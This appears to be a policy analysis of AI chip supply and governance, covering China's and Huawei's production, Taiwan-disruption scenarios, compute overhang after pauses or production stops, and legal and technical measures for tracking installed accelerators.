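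China's chip supply never stopped. Epoch AI estimates that smuggling tripled between 2024 and 2025, and Huawei was also making more chips. Chinese researchers had more hardware each year, though less than they wanted. Their progress is evidence of what developers can do with a slowly growing stock of chips, but a halt would leave developers with a stock that doesn't grow.

The other is that Chinese developers had someone to follow. They could read foreign papers, study foreign models and train their own models on those models' answers. In a worldwide halt, American developers would have nobody ahead of them to copy. The Chinese record is therefore better evidence of how closely a follower can trail a leader than of how fast a leader can move on old chips.

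The shortage has also disrupted model training. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Part of the trouble is Huawei's software, which is much less mature than Nvidia's.

Chinese chips have since become more useful. DeepSeek optimised its V4 model, released in April 2026, for Ascend chips, and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* says that DeepSeek's own infrastructure runs on them. V4 has up to 1 trillion parameters but activates only about 37 billion at a time, which suits a chip that is better at inference than at training. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*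 leaves open whether that claim is plausible. If it is true, China could keep training large models without access to Nvidia chips.

### Who has the chips

In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated from customs records that 72% of the computing power of the world's AI chips had gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, including chips that China made itself. IFP similarly puts the American share at roughly 75%. The research firm Bernstein, cited by UDN, estimates that China had 14% as much AI computing power as the United States in 2025, the same ratio that Epoch AI's figures imply.

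If companies had sold about 44 million H100e by the end of September 2026, these shares would give the United States about 32 million and China about 4 million. The Chinese figure may be too high, because China had only about 2 million nine months earlier and Huawei's output for all of 2026 adds less than 1 million.

National shares also don't show who controls the chips. Five American cloud companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, and some of it is outside the United States. In a conflict, the American government could order these companies to stop renting to Chinese customers. China would then lose computing power that its national share doesn't include.

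China's chips are also more scattered, at least judging by Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site holds 81,000 H100e, 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. Epoch AI expects the site to reach 141,000 H100e in early 2028. Even if China's total stock grew quickly, the country might take longer to match the largest American training runs.

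### What Huawei and SMIC can make

Huawei designs most of China's AI chips, and SMIC is the country's leading manufacturer of processors. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million chips in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million. The gap in computing power is much larger, at the equivalent of 880,000 Nvidia H100s against 23 million, because Huawei's best chip has about half the arithmetic speed of an H100.

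The main limit is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which China has only begun to manufacture. About half of Huawei's 2026 chips, the Ascend 950PR model, probably get around the shortage by using slower memory that Chinese factories can supply in large quantities. Another 430,000 use foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled before the United States restricted it, or that smugglers brought in during 2025. The remaining chips, about 320,000, are the faster 950DT model. Epoch AI thinks 240,000 of these will use Chinese HBM and 80,000 will use smuggled HBM.

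The chips with foreign HBM provide more than 40% of Huawei's computing power for the year, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Even the estimate for Chinese HBM may be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in November that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume and that Huawei had not named its supplier.

Rising prices are also a sign of scarcity. CNews' *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ* (2026) reports, citing Reuters, that Chinese AI chip prices rose 20–50% in two months. Huawei raised the price of a 950DT card to over 250,000 yuan, or about $37,000. Epoch AI had assumed a price of $20,000, at which Nvidia's B300 offered 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar as the 950DT. At the new price, the B300 offers about six times as much.

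SMIC's best process in mass production fits only about half as many transistors into a given area as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin. American export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China, so Epoch AI doesn't expect SMIC to get beyond the equivalent of a 5-nanometre process before 2030. TSMC plans to start making 1.6-nanometre chips by 2028. SMIC also gets fewer working chips from each wafer than TSMC does with comparable processes.

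Chinese manufacturers plan to make up for this with volume. According to UDN, they want to raise their output of advanced wafers from about 30,000 a month in 2025 to more than 500,000 by 2030. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that Chinese AI chips are only two years behind American ones, and that the only real problem is a lack of manufacturing capacity. Epoch AI thinks the technical gap is three to four years and will stay that wide until at least 2030.

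Epoch AI's forecasts of Huawei's output depend heavily on the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei could make chips equivalent to about 1 million H100s in 2028, around 1% of Nvidia's expected output. If China's memory industry expands very rapidly, using 18 times as many wafers for HBM as at the end of 2026, Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030.

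The Council on Foreign Relations is more pessimistic. It says that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei with less than half of Nvidia's output. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output, which would need to grow only 26-fold to match Nvidia's that year. The Council's claim would make more sense if it covered only chips with Chinese HBM, for which Epoch AI puts the gap at nearly 200-fold.

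### How long China would take to match the American stock

Suppose a war or blockade cut off Taiwan at the end of 2026, while China's own factories kept working. The United States would have about 32 million H100e and, apart from whatever it could make at home, no new ones. China would start with about 4 million. If both countries produced chips at a constant rate and none failed, the time China needed would be:

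years to match = (American stock − Chinese stock) ÷ (Chinese output − American output)

With no American output, China would have to make 28 million H100e. The table uses three possible production rates. The lowest is Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei in 2028 using only Chinese HBM. The highest follows Epoch AI's optimistic forecast for 2030, with a guess for 2029. The middle rate, 5 million, is an arbitrary figure between them.

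| Chinese output in H100e | No chips fail | 6% of chips fail each year in both countries | No chips fail, and the US makes 2 million a year from the third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million a year | 28 years | 16 years | Never |
| 5 million a year | 5.6 years | 4.7 years | 8 years |
| 1 million in each of the first two years, 4 million in the third, then 15 million a year | 4.5 years | 4.1 years | 4.8 years |

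Chip failures help China because the United States has more chips to lose. The 2 million H100e in the last column is about a tenth of what the United States received in the year before the assumed halt. TSMC's Arizona site could perhaps make enough silicon for that many, but it could not supply finished accelerators until American packaging plants open.

At the lowest rate, China would take 28 years to catch up. It has no realistic chance of doing so during a halt, because even in pessimistic forecasts, other countries replace most of TSMC's output well before then. Including other Chinese designers changes this only a little. Huawei accounts for about 80% of China's AI chip production, so if the others kept their share, the total would be 1.25 million H100e a year and catching up would take about 22 years.

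Even on the optimistic path, China reaches parity at about the time factories elsewhere might return to their old volume. China would then still be making less per year than the roughly 19 million H100e the United States received in the last year before the assumed halt. So if the halt lasts less than five years, the United States will most likely still have the larger stock at the end.

But the gap would start narrowing immediately. Adding 1 million H100e a year, China would have 6 million after two years, and the American lead would have fallen from 8:1 to about 5:1. Without a halt, if the American stock kept growing 2.5-fold a year and China added chips at the same rate, the lead would have been about 33:1. So a halt could be a large relative gain for China even if its own factories hardly improved.

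The H100e figures also understate how well China would do at inference. Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei's 2028 output would equal 2.8 million H100s in memory bandwidth. The bandwidth of Nvidia's B200 roughly matches its H100e value. If that held for the whole American stock, China could match American bandwidth in about 10 years instead of 28. Huawei's weaker software would cancel part of that advantage.

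These rates assume that China gets no foreign memory, but a halt in Taiwan might make foreign memory easier to get. If TSMC's packaging lines stopped, the South Korean memory makers would lose most of their HBM business, while Huawei would still have processors that need memory.

Epoch AI calculates that with smuggled HBM equal to ten times the domestic supply, Huawei could make about 11 million H100e in 2028. It calls smuggling on that scale implausible because the memory would cost over $40 billion. After a halt, though, South Korean companies might have few other buyers and might sell for much less. If China could make 11 million H100e a year from the beginning, it would match the American stock in two and a half years. This would require SMIC to make enough processors, and the United States would presumably press South Korea hard not to sell. Even so, South Korean memory sales could affect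 the outcome more than anything Huawei did.

### Who would gain

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that the United States might keep much of its lead over China. China also depends on foreign chips, and in a war the United States would almost certainly stop selling them and crack down on smuggling. According to the post, Chinese chip factories would probably be disrupted less than Taiwanese ones, because they would be hard to stop without bombing the mainland. The post also argues that if China disabled American factories, perhaps with cyberattacks, the United States would probably retaliate against Chinese ones. If no one were making chips, the larger American stock might be decisive.

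*High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race* warns that if China becomes independent of Taiwan's factories much sooner than the United States does, any disruption there, whether from war or an earthquake, would leave the United States far more vulnerable. But this argument depends on China being able to produce chips in large numbers. At 1 million H100e a year, its factories would provide only a small advantage.

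A third view is that China would suffer more. *Geopolitics of AI* reports an estimate that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. The estimate is based on how chips of all kinds pass from one industry to another, so it measures damage to the whole economy. China could suffer more economically and still gain ground in AI, because phone and car factories need many chips that aren't used to train models.

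| Result after several years | Factories | Imported tools | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States keeps most of its lead | Attacks stop production in both countries | China can't get replacement parts | South Korea refuses to sell to China |
| China narrows the gap slowly | Chinese factories survive | China can maintain its machines but not expand | China relies on its own HBM |
| China catches up | Chinese factories survive, and recovery elsewhere is slow | Tools keep arriving, or China learns to make them | China's output grows very fast, or South Korea sells to it |

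Chipmaking tools are the biggest obstacle to China catching up. Its plans for new factories depend on continuing to buy machines from abroad. Huawei's plan to stack processors vertically, partly a way around the ban on advanced lithography, also relies on imported equipment for bonding wafers. Export controls don't cover most of that equipment yet, but a war over Taiwan would give the countries that make it a strong reason to stop selling it. An earthquake wouldn't give them that reason, so it could leave China in a better position than a war it started.

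China could retaliate by withholding materials. Ruberry (2026) reports in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* that more than 5% of the equipment and materials American chipmakers buy come from China, and that China has about 90% of the rare earths needed to make semiconductors. Losing these supplies would slow American production when the United States most needed it. The gap in the stock of chips would then depend on which country ran out of essential parts and materials first.

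All of this assumes that Taiwan's factories stop for everyone. The Taiwan war post also considers a settlement in which they survive. China might use a blockade to extract concessions, and the United States might agree to loosen export controls or give China access to technology from TSMC or ASML. China could then gain far more than it would from years of making chips on its own, and the American stock of chips could also grow again.

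## Stopping chip production on purpose to slow AI

Governments could also stop the factories deliberately. Some people who fear that AI will become dangerous before anyone can control it have suggested this, but the idea is easy to confuse with two others:

- A *production stop* ends the manufacture of accelerators. Developers can still use the ones they have however they like.
- A *training cap* limits how much computation anyone may use to train a model. Factories keep making chips.
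- A *development pause* bans work on more capable models for a time. Factories keep making chips.

| Policy | What happens to the stock | What continues | What happens when the policy ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production stop | Grows for up to a year as unfinished and undelivered chips arrive, then slowly shrinks | Training, research and service to users | Factories restart, and new chips reach data centres months later |
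| Training cap | Keeps growing | Service to users, research and training below the cap | Developers can immediately train on everything that has accumulated |
| Development pause | Keeps growing | Service to users and perhaps safety research | The same, with better methods also waiting for use |

A cap on compute can limit operations or hardware. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* gives an example of each, a budget of 10^21 operations a month and a limit of five H100s per owner, but neither would limit the total number of chips in the world.

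A fixed cap on training computation weakens as software improves, so *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) calls for an expert panel to revise the limit regularly. Cunningham and colleagues report that the computation needed to match GPT-2's pre-training performance fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. If efficiency triples every year, a cap of 10^25 operations has to fall to about 4 × 10^23 after three years to keep blocking the same models.

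### What builds up during a pause

A *compute overhang* is existing computing power that nobody is using for frontier AI. The chips could still be serving customers during a development pause, but once the pause ended, developers could move many of them to research and training, and capabilities might jump.

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, works out how much of a pause this would undo. Gan's scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. With no restrictions, this takes 18 months. A laboratory's speed depends on how much its current model helps with research and on its computing power:

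research speed = productivity of the current model × (research compute)^0.5

Four times the compute therefore doubles the speed. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so research capacity doubles every 12 months. The monthly growth rate of research capacity, g, is ln 2 ÷ 12, or about 0.058.

If the laboratory stops in month z and waits d months, the research capacity it misses is:

C = e^(g(z+d)) − e^(gz)

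A milestone that it would have reached in month t now arrives in month t′, where e^(gt′) = e^(gt) + C. For a one-year pause at the very start:

1. z is 0 and d is 12. Capacity doubles in a year, so C = 2 − 1 = 1.
2. Without the pause, the final milestone arrives in month 18, when e^(18g) is 2.83.
3. With the pause, e^(gt′) has to reach 3.83, which happens in month 23.2.

A 12-month pause delays completion by only 5.2 months, because the laboratory resumes with four times as much compute as it had when it stopped and needs just over 11 months for progress that would have taken 18. If the pause instead starts in month 12, C is 4 − 2 = 2, and the last six months of progress take 3.3 months.

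Gan's model includes two kinds of danger. One comes from operating a powerful AI model and grows with time, and the other comes from each advance to a stronger one. Faster progress after a pause isn't necessarily more dangerous, because a laboratory that moves quickly through the later stages spends less time exposed to the first kind. Even if safety research achieved nothing, a year's pause at the start would lower the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points from 75%, but a pause starting after month 12.8 would raise it.

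This result assumes that rushing an advance does not make it more dangerous. Gan notes that if it does, catching up could add to the risk. The 18 months and the 75% are illustrative figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) warns of a compute overhang, comparing unused compute to "dry tinder" that could lead to very fast progress if an international agreement collapsed. As a remedy, it proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", under which each side could destroy data centres that the other had built during the agreement. According to Gan, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) also lists a compute overhang among the ways a pause can backfire.

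### Why a production stop leaves less of an overhang

No chips pile up during a production stop, so developers have no extra computing power waiting when it ends. The table uses Gan's equations to show how much difference this makes. Every policy begins in month 0, and a production stop means that no new chips reach the laboratory. When a temporary stop ends, compute resumes doubling every six months. The 5.2-month delay is Gan's figure, and the rest of the table is an illustration based on the same assumptions.

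| Policy | Final milestone | Delay | Time from halfway up the capability scale to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 18 | None | 2.9 months |
| 12-month pause, chips keep arriving | Month 23.2 | 5.2 months | 2.1 months |
| 12-month production stop, research continues | Month 25.1 | 7.1 months | 4.0 months |
| Both together for 12 months | Month 30 | 12 months | 2.9 months |
| Permanent production stop, research continues | Month 31.7 | 13.7 months | 7.6 months |

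A year without new chips delays the end more than a year without research does. The laboratory comes out of a research pause with all the compute it would have had anyway, whereas after a production stop it has done a year of research but has only a quarter of that compute. The difference would be larger if research depended more on compute. If research speed rose in direct proportion to compute, the research pause would delay the end by about three months and the production stop by about ten.

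The pause also makes the laboratory cross the last part of the scale, where Gan places three-quarters of the danger, faster than it would with no policy, while the production stop makes it cross more slowly. A slower crossing is safer only if people use the time to make the models safer, because the laboratory also operates dangerous models for longer.

If the world's stock of chips would normally grow 2.5-fold a year, a two-year pause in AI development that lets chip production continue would end with 6.25 times the initial computing power, ready to use. A two-year production stop would end with at most a little over twice the initial computing power, because the only additions would be chips already in the supply chain. Developers could use those chips as soon as they arrived.

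Factories closed under an agreement would remain intact, unlike factories damaged in a war, and chip designers could keep working during the halt. If the factories returned to their old volume after two years, with chips about 2.6 times as fast as before, the first full year of output would multiply installed computing power by about 2.5, the same growth rate as before the halt.

The jump would be larger if companies could prepare for it. If the ban covered only finished accelerators, they could stockpile processors and high-bandwidth memory, then package and install them once it ended. They could also build factories, power plants and empty data centres while they waited. Unspent chip budgets could pay for this if investors believed the ban would end soon. But companies still could not buy more chips than factories could make, and a factory started only after the ban ended would take years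 to build.

Better algorithms would be less of an overhang after a production stop than after a pause, because developers who can still train models would use most improvements as soon as they found them. Only methods that need larger training runs would have to wait for new chips, whereas in a pause nearly every improvement would have to wait. The AI Futures Project notes that even if companies had to spend all their compute on serving customers, they might prepare training data for later and would keep finding ways to run models more efficiently.

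### The case for controlling the factories

A government that wants to cap training has to know what chips are doing, which is hard to see from outside a data centre. Chip factories are much easier to find and watch, because TSMC makes nearly all advanced AI processors and three companies make most of the memory those processors use.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists several ways to take advantage of the concentration of chip production. Inspectors could check that a factory made no more than an agreed number of chips, or only approved designs. Governments could restrict lithography machines and wafers, and watch for the construction of new factories. Satellite images and electricity use would help confirm that a closed factory stayed closed. TSMC used 8% of Taiwan's electricity in 2024, so its factories would be hard to run in secret.

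Limiting production could also make an agreement between rivals last longer. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause AI development while their computing power keeps growing. One is six months behind. If it secretly resumes work at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up. If it waits one year, it needs only 8.6 months, and if it waits two years, 5.7, because a secret project would have more compute. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader has to discover the cheating and respond.

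In Gan's main example, the agreement becomes unsustainable after about 19 months, when the inspections needed to deter cheating cost more than either country gains from cooperating. If compute doubles every three months instead of every six, this happens after 11 months. These figures are not forecasts of how long a treaty would last, because the payoffs and inspection costs are invented. But the shrinking warning time depends only on growing compute. If neither country were getting new chips, the time needed to catch up would stay the same.

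This argument holds only if both countries stop producing chips. A ban in Taiwan that left Huawei's suppliers running would help China catch up, and China plans a large expansion of its factories. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that chip production will not always be concentrated enough for this kind of control.

### The case against

The most serious weakness of a production stop is that the world may already have enough chips to build dangerous systems. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10^25 operations as a possible initial threshold for closer scrutiny of a training run. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 30% of peak speed would reach it in less than four days. By September 2026, companies had sold the equivalent of roughly 44 million H100s. In Gan's scenario, even a permanent production stop delays the final milestone by less than 14 months, because AI systems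 do more and more of the research.

That scenario starts with AI that can already automate software engineering. An earlier stop would also delay the arrival of such systems, and estimates based on today's research suggest that a two-year halt would set progress back by well over a year. Cunningham and colleagues judged in September 2026 that AI was not yet improving itself strongly enough for progress to accelerate without more people or chips. The objection is therefore stronger against a late stop than an early one.

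A production stop would also take effect slowly. Chips already in the supply chain would keep coming into use for up to a year, and developers could move installed chips from serving users to research. A government that feared a model due to finish training in three months would have to stop the training run, because closing a chip factory would not keep the model from being finished.

Stopping AI chip production would have a high economic cost, though the halt need not cover every kind of chip. AI chips use only a small share of TSMC's advanced wafers, so TSMC could keep making phone and computer processors. Suppliers of high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging would suffer much more, because they sell mostly to the AI industry. AI users would have to share a stock of accelerators that was already too small in 2026. A cap on the largest training runs would cost far less, because chipmakers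 could keep selling chips and AI companies could keep serving customers.

Scarcity would also make evasion more profitable. Smuggling only moves existing chips, and building a secret factory for advanced ones would be extremely difficult. A company could more easily exploit the definition of a banned chip, as Nvidia did when it designed weaker chips to fit American export rules. If a treaty defined AI chips by their peak arithmetic speed, designers might offer chips with slower arithmetic and more memory, which would still be very useful for running AI agents.

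Chips hidden before the agreement would be a bigger problem than secret factories, because a production stop preserves their value. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a discussion of an AI Futures Project proposal, estimates that a secret project would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that leading laboratories had before the deal. If the legal fleets then grew 2.5-fold a year, the secret project would have less than 1/400 of their compute after three years. If production had stopped, its share would fall no lower than about 1/70, once the legal fleets had installed the chips already in the supply chain. The other side would then have a smaller computing advantage to respond with if the secret project succeeded.

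Existing chips would still need monitoring after a production stop. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments need largely the same monitoring to slow AI development as to halt it, and that lasting restraint of almost any kind requires international verification. But the number of chips to monitor would stop growing within about a year of a production stop.

### Which proposals limit production

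Al Ramiah and colleagues propose production limits most directly. Their "Compute Pause Button" is meant to prevent training above a chosen threshold by combining production limits and quotas with export controls, a registry of chips, and technical locks on what the hardware can do. They expect all of these measures to be necessary. Most of the team are independent researchers, but one is from PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development.

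The technical governance team at MIRI, a research institute that warns of human extinction from AI, has drafted an international agreement that would mainly restrict large-scale training and dangerous research. A coalition led by the United States and China would track chips and verify their use. People could keep using current AI applications, and a ban on all new AI chips is only a fallback.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a broader policy called Plan A. In Gan's summary, the United States and China would reach an agreement in 2029, pause frontier development at the level of top human experts in 2035, and resume it in 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* says the two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips and send all chips, old and new, to data centres that both could audit. Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* says governments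 would limit how fast new computing power came into use, auction permits for it, and pay the proceeds to citizens. The plan would slow the growth of the installed stock of chips without stopping production.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, that would bar countries from importing advanced chips unless an international agency had certified their AI regulation. This would restrict who could buy chips, but factories could still make as many as the approved countries wanted.

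The 2026 calls to slow AI had more prominent backers but were less specific about hardware. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies, by IFP's count, signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar case. Gan cites his argument that slower gains in capability could allow a year or two for safety research and testing. Neither the request nor the argument involves limiting chip production.

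The AI Futures Project responded to the letter with four options for the United States:

1. Companies temporarily stop improving frontier models, for example by spending all their compute on outside customers.
2. They spend at least 70% of their compute on customers and 25% on published safety research, which leaves 5% for making models more capable.
3. They use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to automate AI research.
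4. They keep the risk of an existential catastrophe below a set level, such as 1% a month, as judged by outside assessors.

None of the four options limits chip production, so if chips kept arriving, the 5% in the second option would amount to more computing power every year. The AI Futures Project lists the supply of compute among the things a government could restrict, perhaps under the Defense Production Act, but does not include this in its recommendations.

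| Proposal | Main backers | Does it limit chip production? |
|---|---|---|
| Compute Pause Button | Independent researchers and a co-author from PauseAI | Yes, with limits and quotas |
| Draft international agreement | MIRI's technical governance team | Only as a fallback |
| Plan A | AI Futures Project | Partly, through joint control of supply and permits for new computing power |
| Secure Chips Agreement | A 2025 proposal modelled on nuclear treaties | No, it limits imports |
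| *Pacing the Frontier* | More than 1,300 employees of AI companies | No |
| Four options for the United States | AI Futures Project | No |

There is little organised support for a complete production stop as the main way to slow AI. Even the proposals that include production limits combine them with control of existing chips, and that control would be far more urgent in an emergency. The AI Futures Project thinks that if the United States and China wanted to pause without having prepared, each might have to switch off most of its GPUs for a time, because neither could yet verify how the other was using its own.

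## Rules for chips that are already installed

An export licence applies when someone ships or sells a chip, and manufacturers build in security features at the factory, so neither affects an accelerator that a company bought in 2024 and is still running.

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require companies such as Nvidia to add location-verification technology to chips before exporting them, as Reuters reported in *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, the requirement would also cover re-exports and transfers within a country. The bill would therefore apply to an installed chip only if its owner re-exported or transferred it.

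### How long new chips take to replace old ones

Suppose that from a certain date every new chip has a feature that reports its location or meters its use. If the stock grows by a factor g each year and no chips fail, then after t years:

share of the stock with the feature = 1 − 1/g^t

| What happens to production | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock keeps growing 2.5-fold a year | 60% | 84% | 94% |
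| Sales stay flat at the last year's level | 38% | 55% | 64% |
| New chips stop after one year | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| New chips stop when the rule begins | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In a production halt, newer chips' share of the total would stay about the same, even as chips failed. If 10% of the older chips and 3% of the newer ones failed each year, a 60% share would rise to only 69% after five years.

A halt in chip production conflicts with controls built into chips. A government that wanted both would have to introduce the feature first and delay the halt while factories made chips with it. After two years, 84% of the stock would have the feature, but the stock would also be 6.25 times as large, and the halt was meant to prevent that growth.

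The 84% is also only partly reassuring. If the stock grew from 44 million H100e to 275 million in those two years, the original 44 million would still lack the feature. They would be a smaller share of the total, but a secret cluster requires a certain number of chips, regardless of how many others exist.

A law that covered only exports would have even less effect. If the United States kept receiving 72% of new computing power, as Epoch AI finds it has since 2022, at most 24% of the world's stock would have the feature after two years, unless chipmakers chose to put it in everything they sold.

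### What American law covers

The US government's most direct attempt to regulate installed chips was a November 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office. BIS wanted to stop companies from getting around export restrictions by using chips remotely in third countries (BIS, 2026).

The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that gives companies based in China or certain other countries access to more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is a little over a third of the cluster DeepSeek used to train V3.

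The rule covers installed chips if their use changes. If a Malaysian data centre buys chips to serve local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company, its operator needs a licence once the amount rented passes the limit, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that the requirement applies even if the current holder had no part in the original sale.

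Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Earlier guidance had let legitimate operators keep using their chips "until further notice", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

The rule may not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to say its rules didn't cover renting out computing power, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it authority to regulate remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation.

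The rule is also narrow. It exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems and does not limit what American companies do with their own chips. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that share work, so a Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected sites.

| Measure | What it does about installed chips | Status in early December 2026 |
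|---|---|---|
| BIS rule on remote access | Requires a licence if their use changes as described | In force since 19 November |
| Chip Security Act | Very little unless the owner passes them on | Cleared for the annual defence bill |
| AI Overwatch Act | Aims to stop Chinese AI companies from using chips abroad remotely | Cleared for the annual defence bill |
| Remote Access Security Act | Lets the Commerce Department license remote use | The House has passed it |
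| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Creates a whistleblower programme on smuggling | The Senate passed it in May |

Congress had not yet passed the defence bill. But it has passed one every year for half a century, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, and congressional leaders had agreed to include both chip measures. Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (2026) and NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program* (2026) report the status of the other two bills.

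The defence package also includes the Match Act, which would make companies such as ASML get American permission to service restricted chipmaking machines in China. That would give the American government some control over machines that are already installed, because these machines, unlike most accelerators, need their makers' engineers.

### Tools that can reach installed chips

| Tool | What it detects | What it misses | How mature it is |
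|---|---|---|---|
| Register of owners | Declared chips that move or disappear | Chips that nobody declared | Mostly a proposal |
| Reports by cloud companies | Customers who rent a lot of computing power | Owners' own use, and customers hiding behind shell companies | American rules require some checks and reports |
| Software and firmware | Identity, condition and sometimes location of connected chips | Chips kept offline | In use on a small part of the stock |
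| Inspection | Chips missing from known sites, or hidden in suspected ones | Sites that nobody suspects | Long used for nuclear material, barely begun for chips |
| Power monitoring | Large unexplained electricity use | Small clusters, and clusters inside ordinary data centres | Meters exist, but can't identify AI work by themselves |
| Moving chips to declared sites | Missing chips and, with monitoring, banned uses | Chips that owners keep back | A proposal |

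*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues for registering chips instead of data centres. A rule for every site above 5 megawatts would cover hundreds or thousands of data centres. Most would have no AI chips, so inspectors would have to look for the chips anyway. Some would run classified government networks, and no country wants foreigners visiting those sites.

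A register would have to start from the serial numbers that manufacturers and distributors hold, because public sales estimates are too rough. A 5% error in a total of 44 million H100e is 2.2 million H100e, more than three times Epoch AI's estimate of all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

Chip failures would also make the register harder to verify. If 3% of the stock failed each year, owners would truthfully report losing about 1.3 million H100e in the first year. A dishonest owner could report working chips as failed and sell them. Inspectors could demand to see the failed chips, but after a halt, owners would also be taking broken servers apart for spares, which would make the failed chips harder to count.

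Cloud companies know who pays them, so their reports can cover rented chips without anyone visiting a data centre. BIS now expects exporters to keep records of the checks that foreign data centres make on who owns their customers. For shipments to American companies in Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, exporters can avoid the new licence requirement by filing monthly reports of the products, quantities and end users.

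These checks are only as reliable as the customer's paperwork. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of IAPS says smugglers often use a shell company that imports chips legally into a country such as Malaysia, relabels them, ships them to China and then disappears. Some shipments contain 10,000 GPUs.

Software can check the chips themselves. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, a small program that a data centre installs on its servers, sends Nvidia information about each GPU's use, temperature and faults. On Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips it can also perform *attestation*, a cryptographic check that the GPU is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its firmware. Nvidia does not offer this check for the older Hopper chips. The program only reads data, so it can't slow or stop a GPU.

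The service was optional when Nvidia introduced it, and Nvidia said that its GPUs had no tracking hardware or kill switches. On 30 November 2026 the company announced that it would require the service at neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the service was monitoring more than 100,000 GPUs. That is under 2% of the Hopper and Blackwell chips that Nvidia had sold outside China by October 2025. Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for refusing, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

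Timing a signal can also verify a chip's location. A trusted server at a known place contacts the chip, which replies with its cryptographic identity. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 2 milliseconds means that the chip is less than 300 kilometres away. The owner could delay the reply, but that would only make the chip appear farther away. A chip in Beijing would take at least 30 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, about 4,500 kilometres away.

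Transformer reports a successful demonstration of firmware tracking on H100s, so it could work for many chips already in use. But a chip doesn't reply if it is dead or if someone has disconnected it from the internet, and a missing reply doesn't show which has happened. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes using firmware tracking only to supplement other methods.

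Inspectors have to look for chips that transmit nothing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests putting cameras in data centres and comparing buildings with their plans to rule out hidden rooms, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency already checks the designs of nuclear facilities. To find undeclared sites, inspectors could use infrared satellite images and the records of companies that supply data-centre equipment. They could also get information from staff, since a secret data centre still needs technicians and people to maintain the cooling. *An International Agreement* proposes interviews, protection for whistleblowers, and sting operations against people who trade in unmonitored chips.

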